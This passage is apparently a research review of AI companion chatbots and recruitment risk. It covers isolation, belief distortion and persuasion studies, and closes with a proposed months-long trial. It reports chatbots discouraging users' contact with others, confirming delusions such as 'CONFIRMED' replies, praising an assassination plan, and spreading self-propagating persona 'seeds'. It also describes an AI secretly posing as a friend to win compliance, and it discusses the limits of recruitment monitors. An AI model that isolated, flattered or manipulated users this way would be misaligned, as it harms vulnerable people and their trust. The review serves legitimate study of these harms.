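Some companions competed openly with the people in a user's life. When a Character.AI user visited her boyfriend in another city, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person instead of with it. More often, users gave their companions time without being asked. A Replika user revising for an exam gave up video games and calls with friends, and texted her companion every night until she fell asleep. A Character.AI user skipped classes to chat. Another woman said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim".

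Many participants had turned to a companion because they were already lonely. The displacement also didn't always last. The Replika user ended the relationship after her exam. She started college with more confidence, which she credited to the companion's pep talks, and made many friends. An evaluator who measured her social life only during the exam weeks would have recorded growing isolation.

Stigma may isolate users as effectively as jealousy does. One man said the worst part of his relationship with ChatGPT was that he couldn't tell anyone, because people would call him crazy. A user of the companion app Kindroid lied to his friends, who were strongly against AI. Neither said the chatbot had told him to keep quiet, but secrecy still kept their friends from objecting. Mockery also gives users a reason to prefer the chatbot, which doesn't mock them.

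In the Elon University survey, 6% of companion users said the AI sometimes discouraged them from talking with other people. This is the nearest thing to a rate for active discouragement, but it depends on users noticing the discouragement and admitting to it.

### Supplying a doctrine or a mission

The largest study of how chatbots affect people's beliefs in ordinary use is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading private chats themselves. They were looking for disempowerment, which they define as a user coming to believe something false, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They usually rated only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did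 next.

| What the company counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | People using it in a week |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | Messages |
| Severe potential for Claude to distort beliefs | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations |

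These rates have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the products. If one user in 1,000 has a single worrying conversation in a week, and the average user has ten conversations that week, the rate is 0.1% of users but 0.01% of conversations. Rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all traffic.

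In the severe cases, users claimed to be prophets, chosen ones or the targets of a conspiracy, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The user, rather than Claude, usually introduced the belief, then asked for confirmation and built on the answer. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the chat went on. Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence that this drift happens in real use. One cluster of about 50 conversations included users who had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of what they now believed, and most of them showed no regret.

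Conversations in which users were more attached to Claude, or treated it as an authority, were more likely to show that a distortion had affected the user. This fits the idea that a bond makes people easier to influence, but a person in crisis may cling to a chatbot and lose touch with reality without one causing the other.

The classifier is a weak point. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A disagreement between "moderate" and "severe" therefore counts as a match, even though it could change the 0.076% considerably. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, they couldn't follow someone like Ines, whose beliefs changed over three months. They regard their counts of actual harm as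 a lower bound, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a psychiatric review of 17 more extreme cases. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues looked at people whose delusions had appeared in media reports. The common themes were a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI was sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it. Journalists had chosen these cases because they were striking. There also isn't enough research to tell whether chatbots produce a new kind of delusion or give an old one a new subject.

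Milder versions appeared among Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants, four of whom wondered or believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion beyond the screen. One man saw his ChatGPT companion as a god and told her he would go to her when he died. By his account, he proposed this himself.

### Asking users to act

The reported case closest to recruitment began in the spring of 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Reddit users who thought they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot, usually ChatGPT running the model GPT-4o. Lopez calls the characters these chatbots took on "spiral personas" because they repeatedly use the spiral as a symbol of consciousness and unity.

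A typical user introduced the persona on Reddit by posting a long manifesto it had written. The persona's text gradually replaced the user's posts about earlier interests. The user then took up a project, such as founding a forum or website, campaigning for AI rights, or publishing "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. Some users also saved "spores", files describing a persona in enough detail to restore it later or move it to another company's model.

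These people adopted a cause, gave it their time and looked for converts. If the chatbot brought them to the cause, they count as recruits. But Lopez found only a few transcripts, and in those the user had often begun by pasting in a "seed" from the internet, a prompt meant to awaken an AI. Someone who tries such a prompt is already a seeker, in Lofland and Stark's sense, and the person who published it did some of the recruiting.

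Nobody knows how many cases there were. In the discussion below the post, Lopez reported recording 115 on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Even 20,000 would have been about one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's daily users. Lopez was also searching for accounts that fitted the pattern, and people who grew bored with their persona after a week would have left little to find.

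One commenter objected that the word "parasitic" ignores what the users believed. The commenter argued that if users thought a sentient being was in trouble, posting its messages was a sensible way to help, so their behaviour was misguided altruism. This is a good argument against the biological metaphor, but it does little to show that users weren't recruited, since Miss Lee's converts also acted on sincere beliefs. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the motive, because the personas also gave users an inflated sense of importance.

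Another commenter compared the chatbot to a convex mirror that enlarges whatever the user brings to it. This doesn't easily explain why people with very different backgrounds ended up posting about the same few themes. The shared themes could reflect an aim of the model's own rather than drift, but there are more ordinary explanations. The users were running the same model, with the same training data and stylistic habits, and they were reading each other's posts and borrowing each other's seeds. Lopez argues that the themes arose independently, citing some users who were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. But users could have had the same reaction if one model had told them all much the same thing.

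Such cases became less common after August 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o and then restored it within days because users campaigned for it. In comments on a later LessWrong post, *Persona Parasitology*, someone who had tracked the original cases said that only about half were still active in December. A forum moderator estimated that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Another commenter thought the subject was overblown, arguing that people want more horror stories about AI than there are real cases. The decline suggests that the cases depended heavily on one model, but moderators removing the posts and press reports on chatbots and psychosis may also have contributed.

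To determine whether the user or the persona led the other, a researcher would need complete chat histories that begin before the first mention of awakening. These histories would show whether the persona asked the user to publish its messages or the user offered to.

### Criminal and civil cases

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. When he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise". He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and received a nine-year sentence in October 2023.

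The messages are real, and the companion clearly encouraged him, but it didn't give him the idea. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre and had earlier applied for military and police posts to get close to the royal family. He had joined Replika only that December. The chatbot reinforced a plan he already had, and nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without its encouragement.

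The lawsuits are weaker evidence, because most of what the public knows about them comes from the plaintiffs' complaints. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans and come between him and his family. OpenAI denied responsibility.

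If the allegations are true, these cases are evidence of dependence and perhaps of social encapsulation, but neither family alleges that a chatbot won their son over to a cause. Lawyers pick the worst messages out of thousands, so an evaluator studying such a case would need the full logs, including the messages in which the chatbot urged the boy to get help.

### What chatbots do well

Chatbots also direct users back to other people. In an example from OpenAI, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give the user, "not replace them". OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared 507 replies in difficult conversations found 42% fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77%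 of the time across the topics they rated, so even experts sometimes disagree about what a good reply is.

Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had clearly benefited. One took her medication more regularly because her companion reminded her. A man whose former girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone was surprised when his ChatGPT companion encouraged him to move on with his life. None of Flourish's 200 goodbyes was manipulative, which shows that a companion app doesn't have to pressure its users to stay.

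A chatbot that first responds well may give in when a user persists, however. When an 18-year-old told DeepSeek that she loved it, it gently turned her down and said she should love someone in the real world. She kept telling it how she felt, and after three or four days it agreed to be with her. A test with a single declaration of love would have recorded only the safe reply. Even when a chatbot keeps recommending other support, users may not seek it. Sharma and colleagues describe heavily dependent users who avoided the sources of support Claude had recommended.

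Safeguards can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A woman whose companion ran on Claude recalled that it had promised to love her forever. It had also told her that if a later version turned cold, she should tell that version it was not her Claude. After a safety update it refused intimate conversation, and they argued. She blamed the company, as most participants did when a restriction interfered with the relationship. The same reaction to outside interference would help a movement keep its recruits.

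### Why a warning sign can't identify a recruit

If a company used all these signs to find individual users who are being drawn in, most of the people it flagged could be false positives, because such users are rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is being drawn in, and a monitor catches 90% of such users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 90 of the 100 true cases and 999 of the other 99,900 users. Only about 8% of the 1,089 people flagged would be true cases.

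OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. For half the flags in this example to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 unaffected users. Nobody has shown that a recruitment monitor can be that accurate, or even that it can catch 90% of cases, because there is no set of confirmed recruits to test it on.

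The false alarms would include novelists, people who enjoy role-play, and people who talked to a chatbot about their grief and then joined a church for their own good reasons. When Sharma and colleagues looked for users who treated Claude as their master, their classifier also wrongly flagged conversations in which users made Claude call them master.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an equally accurate and completely independent monitor examined the 1,089 flagged users, it would keep 81 of the true cases and about ten of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. Real monitors are seldom independent, though. A novelist who writes convincing cult dialogue is likely to fool both, and may also fool a human reviewer who reads the same transcript. Asking the person about their life outside the chat would be a better second check, but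 it intrudes on someone who is probably fine.

Counting flags across all users avoids accusing anyone, but it has a similar weakness. In the example, the monitor flags 1.09% of users. It would flag 1.18% if the number of true cases doubled, and 1.19% if the number of cases stayed the same but the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. A new model with a more effusive style could easily cause a change of that size, so the company would have to measure the false-alarm rate again after every update before interpreting the trend.

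## What experiments with people have found so far

Researchers have seldom studied persuasion and relationships together. Most persuasion experiments don't involve a relationship, and experiments on relationships with chatbots last for days or weeks and mostly measure closeness, loneliness and wellbeing.

### One conversation with a stranger

A chatbot can change a person's firmly held belief without having a relationship with them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials, in which belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

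Conversation seems to persuade better than a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either discussed a political issue with a model or read one persuasive message it had written. Talking with GPT-4o moved their agreement 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than reading its message, a gain of 41%, and with GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%. The conversations averaged nine minutes, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. Part of the gain may come from the extra text, since a conversation contains more of it than a single message.

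Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows the average shift relative to participants who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

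| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people individually, and no estimate exceeded the AI's average.

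Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An AI companion could keep repeating its case, unlike a canvasser who meets someone once, but an experiment with a single conversation can't show whether the effects of repetition add up.

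### Facts or rapport

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

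The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the number of all claims, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. So a movement with a weak case could still benefit from a chatbot that argues for it at length.

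Rapport seemed to add little. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts.

But the experiment doesn't rule out rapport. Shortening the AI's replies lowered people's ratings of how informed they felt by 11.8 points and how understood they felt by 6.8. Going by the paper's figures, the coached debaters also made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation, yet they matched the shortened AI, which made 12. Something besides the number of claims must have helped them, and rapport is one candidate. A 14-minute conversation with a stranger also gives rapport little time to develop. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that messages between people who already know each other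 can be unusually effective.

### From opinions to actions

A chatbot that is good at changing people's opinions may not be good at getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour such as signing a petition. Giving people information about an issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes but was the worst way to change their behaviour. How much people said they had learned predicted attitude change (a correlation of 0.85) but not behaviour (−0.16).

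The second correlation is very uncertain. The reported p-values imply that it is based on only about eight strategies, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. Facts may still help move people to act, but an evaluator can't assume that a model's score on an opinion test predicts whether people would join anything.

The right facts can affect behaviour, at least when acting on them costs little. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Others talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject.

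Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. Participants were giving away money they had just received, which is easier than taking $200 out of savings. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Weeks with a companion

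The largest trial of chatbot relationships varied how warm the chatbot was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, spoke of having feelings and experiences, and gradually disclosed more about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and to either personal conversations or policy debates. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

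People bonded more with the warm versions. On 100-point scales, they felt about 10 points better understood than people who used the cold versions, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. The difference from an ordinary chatbot is probably smaller, because the cold versions were deliberately cold. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off.

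Measures of the bond moved in different directions over time. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Sadness at the end of conversations rose, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Evaluators would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the relationship was fading, depending on whether they measured only enjoyment or only distress at parting.

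The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the chatbot more than the chatbot's warmth did. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice or using its information. Personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with policy debates, while warmth raised it by 2.7. The gap between personal and policy conversations also widened, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This suggests that Ines's talks about her father might matter more than the app's warmth. However, policy debates give people little advice to act on in their own lives, which may explain part of the difference.

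Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks, but participants' views on whether AI is conscious had shifted. This shift is the closest the trial comes to showing that a relationship can pass on a doctrine. However, the warm versions' replies included claims to have experiences, and participants may have been responding to those claims rather than to the relationship.

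*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 participants. Those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random but let people decide how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way around.

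*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion or not, rather than letting them choose. For at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, the 183 participants either chatted with Replika or played word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect people thought the activity had on their relationships. Replika users wanted company and support more than the game players did after one and two weeks, but this difference was gone by the third.

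With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed smaller harms or benefits. For security, the researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which discouraged the kind of confiding that seems to build a bond.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, usually positive effects on their relationships with friends and family. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the chatbot affects the rest of a person's life because the person sees a mind in it. This is plausible, but they didn't vary how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and people who enjoyed the chats might have rated both the chatbot and its effects more generously. Even among participants who played word games instead, those who attributed more of a mind to the games reported larger effects on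 their social lives.

In the month-long experiment by Hwang and colleagues, companion users talked to a new chatbot less often, once a week, and came to see it more like their own. The experiment had no comparison group, and only 84 of the original 110 users remained in the fourth week. People who disliked the new chatbot may have been more likely to drop out, which would make the remaining users look more attached.

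A chatbot's knowledge of a person's life may contribute less to closeness than regular contact does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third's had no personal information. Closeness and perceived usefulness changed mainly with repeated contact and less with which chatbot people had, though personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. Because every group talked to a chatbot every day, some of the change could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

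The same trial also tested deference on its last day. Participants had to come up with uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The AI offered some impossible suggestions, and the researchers counted how many people accepted. An evaluator could use a similar task to test whether people defer more to a companion they have known for months, without asking anyone to join or pay for anything.

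### Weeks of persuasion

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults had persuasive conversations with the same AI model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation once a week for four weeks. After each session they rated how much their opinion had changed and said how they would divide a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

The conversations in this study were closer to a debating exercise than to recruitment, though the study superficially resembles a recruitment experiment. The researchers told the model to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and never to let them change the subject. The study had no comparison group that skipped the conversations. The final dataset included only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered, and those willing to complete four such debates may be unusually interested in arguing with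 an AI.

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues remains the best test of persuasion by a familiar assistant. Besides the hidden campaign about basic income, it included a smaller test in the third week, in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant either presented social media favourably or gave a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations afterwards and by 0.10 three weeks later. The assistant could evidently persuade people once they were discussing the subject.

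Mentions of basic income in the hidden campaign were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one. Their effect may also have faded quickly. The campaign's effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those whose conversations had offered one within a week. Since people chose what to talk about, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

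Participants had the openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot inside the final survey. Velez and colleagues therefore can't say what the relationship adds to persuasion, which would require comparing that chatbot with the familiar assistant making the same argument.

### A week of texting with a hidden AI

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then steers them towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. Of the published experiments, theirs comes closest to building a relationship and then testing whether the person complies with a request.

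The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI. The other was a university recruit with six hours of training. Both partners followed a week-long plan adapted from scammers' methods but kept the conversations platonic. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

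On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated their trust in each partner by answering questions about reliability, confiding, and feeling connected. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished.

Overall, participants trusted the AI more than their other partner (p = 0.007). A gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if people trusted both equally. The evidence for a gap was strongest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020), and weaker for reliability (p = 0.076) and trust in online communication (p = 0.085). Several participants praised the AI as a listener, and one said talking to it was "almost addictive".

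The paper labels its effect sizes "r", which normally means a correlation, but they match the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. On that measure, the overall gap in trust is 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1, so the advantage could be slight or very large.

Compliance was 46% with the AI and 18% with the human partners. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate significantly higher but report no statistical test of the difference.

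### What 22 people can show

The paper gives percentages without counts. With 22 participants, the closest counts are 10 people who installed the AI's app and 4 who installed the human's. Ten out of 22 is 45.45%, which gives the reported 46% only if rounded twice, first to 45.5%, but no other count is closer. The 95% confidence intervals for these counts are about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human partners.

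The overlap between these intervals doesn't show whether the partners differed, because every participant dealt with both. The appropriate test is McNemar's exact test, which counts only the people who installed one app and not the other. If neither partner had an advantage, each of these people would be equally likely to favour the AI or the human.

If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. If each of the six was equally likely to favour either partner, the chance of all six favouring the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The paper doesn't report how many people installed both apps, so other possible overlaps need checking too.

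| Installed both | Only the AI's | Only the human's | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

The result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only in the first case. That case is possible, since some people may install whatever a friend suggests. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have installed both, and the p-value would be about 0.11. The researchers could resolve this by reporting how many people installed both.

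The human partners and the AI made different requests, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext. The AI had first mentioned its app two days earlier, saying it was helping a friend improve it. Some participants may have installed the productivity app because they wanted one, or as a favour to someone with a stake in it. Swapping the apps and pretexts for half of the participants would have separated the partner's influence from the appeal of the request.

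Participants also typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI rather than the human. This extra contact could be how the AI gained their trust. It could also reflect the human partners, who were doing this as part of their jobs after six hours of training. A practised scammer or a chattier person might have matched the AI.

Ten of the 32 participants withdrew, which is a high rate for a one-week study. Gressel and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to lack of time or interest, not harm, but people who lose interest in their partners are probably less likely to do them favours. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, compliance would have been 31% for the AI and 13% for the humans. The p-values in the table would not change, because a participant who refuses both requests does not favour either partner.

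Higher trust may not explain the higher compliance. The participants rated their partners after the request, so the request could have changed the ratings. The paper also doesn't report whether the people who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app. No one received the request from a stranger on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much a week of friendship increased compliance.

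These participants also thought they were texting a person. Someone who uses Replika knows it is software and may respond differently to its requests for favours. The experiment is therefore more informative about covert recruitment through a fake online friend than about recruitment by an openly artificial companion.

### The missing experiment

The table shows how close each of the longer trials came to testing recruitment.

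| Trial | Length | What the researchers varied | Belief measured | Action measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmth, subject and memory | Whether AI is conscious | Self-reported use of the AI's advice |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | Views of AI | Continued use after the study |
| Hwang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Nothing | Views of the chatbot | None |
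| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Source of personal information | Views of AI and its advice | Accepting impossible suggestions |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 4 weeks | Model and topic | Self-rated change of opinion | Hypothetical gift to charity |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | Hidden or open persuasion | Support for basic income | None for the cause |
| Gressel and colleagues | 1 week | Human or AI partner | None | Installing an app |

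None of these experiments had a chatbot form a relationship with one group of people but not another, then ask both groups to do something for a cause. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether a bond with a chatbot makes people more likely to be recruited.

Sceptics can reasonably say that strong manipulation of individuals by chatbots remains unproven. The large effects come from conversations that people were paid to have, and most of the effect on opinions is gone within a year. In the longest trial, a familiar assistant had little influence. Research on how people persuade each other also gives reasons for doubt. A 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that flattery and similar tactics reliably made the people who used them more liked, but did not necessarily get them what they wanted. Making a small request before a large one has had a much weaker average effect in later studies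 than in the 1966 experiment with lawn signs.

People who worry about this risk point to scams that already happen outside the laboratory. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, as well as five victims. Weeks of friendly texting lead some people to hand over very large sums to someone they have never met. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies. None described an operation that AI ran from start to finish, and senior human staff took over when it was time to ask for money. The operators also drop unpromising targets early, so their successes don't show how often an ordinary person would give in.

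The evidence supports the sceptics when it comes to the average volunteer. It is much weaker for the rare person who is unusually susceptible, because the trials are too small to include many such people and the published results are mostly averages. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would follow an AI companion into a movement. The chance that the 78 people who finished three weeks with Replika included even one such person would be less than 8%. The 2,028 people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would have included about two, and recruiting both would hardly have changed the averages.

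## Designing a study that lasts months

Researchers may already have collected some of the missing evidence on whether a bond with a chatbot makes people easier to recruit. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues also had participants talk with their chatbot every week about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but left those results for a separate paper. A recruiter would probably ask less often, and only once the relationship had formed. A trial of that approach could run for 14 weeks, with a single request in week 12.

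### The question and the participants

Testing whether a chatbot can recruit people requires comparing groups, because some people will accept almost any invitation. For example, a study could have a chatbot invite people to join a volunteer project, and measure whether more of them join if it has been acting as a friend than if it has spent the same number of hours helping them with tasks.

The evaluator then has to choose between existing companion users and the general public. Existing users are more like the people at risk, but they enter the trial already attached to another chatbot. A general sample will also include some of them. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 8% did so weekly. When conversations ended, heavy AI users were about 11 points sadder on a 100-point scale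 than people who had rarely or never used AI. Excluding heavy users would remove many of the people most likely to bond.

It is better to keep such people in the trial and spread them evenly across the groups, excluding only those the trial could put at risk. Velez and colleagues balanced their groups with block randomisation. They sorted 3,160 people into 158 blocks of 20 with similar views, trust in the assistant and use of it, then randomly assigned the people within each block to groups. A trial of AI companions could form its blocks from earlier companion use, loneliness and number of confidants.

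People who volunteer for a long study are unusual. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit 3,160 participants, or about 1,570 invitations per participant. People who agree to talk to a chatbot for months may also be more willing than most to join things. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the share of participants who join may be higher than it would be among the public.

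Velez and colleagues also waited four weeks before assigning anyone to a group, and left out people who had stopped taking part by then. Of the 4,423 who enrolled, 3,196 remained eligible. Screening people this way reduces dropout after assignment but makes the sample less typical. In a trial of companion chatbots, the waiting period should not include a chatbot, because people would start to bond with whichever version they used first. Two weeks of diaries about contact with other people would filter out the least reliable volunteers just as well, and would show who was already withdrawing from friends.

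### What the evaluator can randomise

Researchers can randomly assign only what they control, such as how warmly the chatbot talks, whether it remembers the participant and whether it sends the first message. These features make a bond more likely, but researchers can't assign a participant to become fond of the chatbot. The trial therefore measures the effects of the features. Determining whether the bond causes those effects is a separate, harder problem.

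The trial could have three groups, all using the same underlying model.

| Group | The chatbot | Encouragement to see friends |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Warm, asks about the person's life, remembers earlier talks, writes first | None |
| Relational with friends | The same | Suggests calling or meeting someone each week |
| Task-focused | Polite, helps with writing and planning, keeps no personal memories, waits for the person to write | None |

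Combining several features in the relational version gives the strongest contrast, but if more people in that group join, the evaluator won't know which feature was responsible. Testing one feature at a time can also mislead, because features interact. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to judge a flood-defence budget for an invented city, then had them talk to an assistant that argued against the experts. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, and so did tailoring explanations to the person's job or hobbies. Using both restored its persuasiveness, but not beyond that of the plain version. Warmth here meant greetings, praise and emojis, which is much less than friendship. Still, a first trial should probably test the whole combination. If it has an effect, later trials can test which features are responsible.

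The relational version should be moderately warm, because moderate warmth produced the most attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The task-focused version should be as polite as an ordinary assistant, because a deliberately cold one would exaggerate the difference. The two versions will still differ in sycophancy as well as friendliness. As Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer, its average score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. People might follow a relational chatbot's suggestion because it has agreed with them for three months, whether or not they feel close to it.

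Over 12 weeks, some people in the task-focused group will ask their chatbot to be friendlier, and it may comply. Kirk and colleagues simulated requests to change a chatbot's manner. When models had written instructions to be warm and users asked them to act more like a tool, their warmth fell by about four points on a ten-point scale, which nearly erased the difference the researchers wanted to study. Setting warmth by adjusting a model's internal activity kept the shift below a quarter of a point, but researchers can't make such adjustments to most commercial chatbots. An evaluator who has to rely on written instructions should score a sample of conversations for warmth every week to see whether the versions are converging.

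The chatbot's instructions can also have side effects. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, one group used a chatbot that would remember them in later sessions. After the first session, when the chatbot had nothing to remember yet, this group was less inclined to take its advice than the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the extra instructions on how to personalise replies caused the difference. Comparing the groups after one session, before any relationship could have formed, would reveal such a difference.

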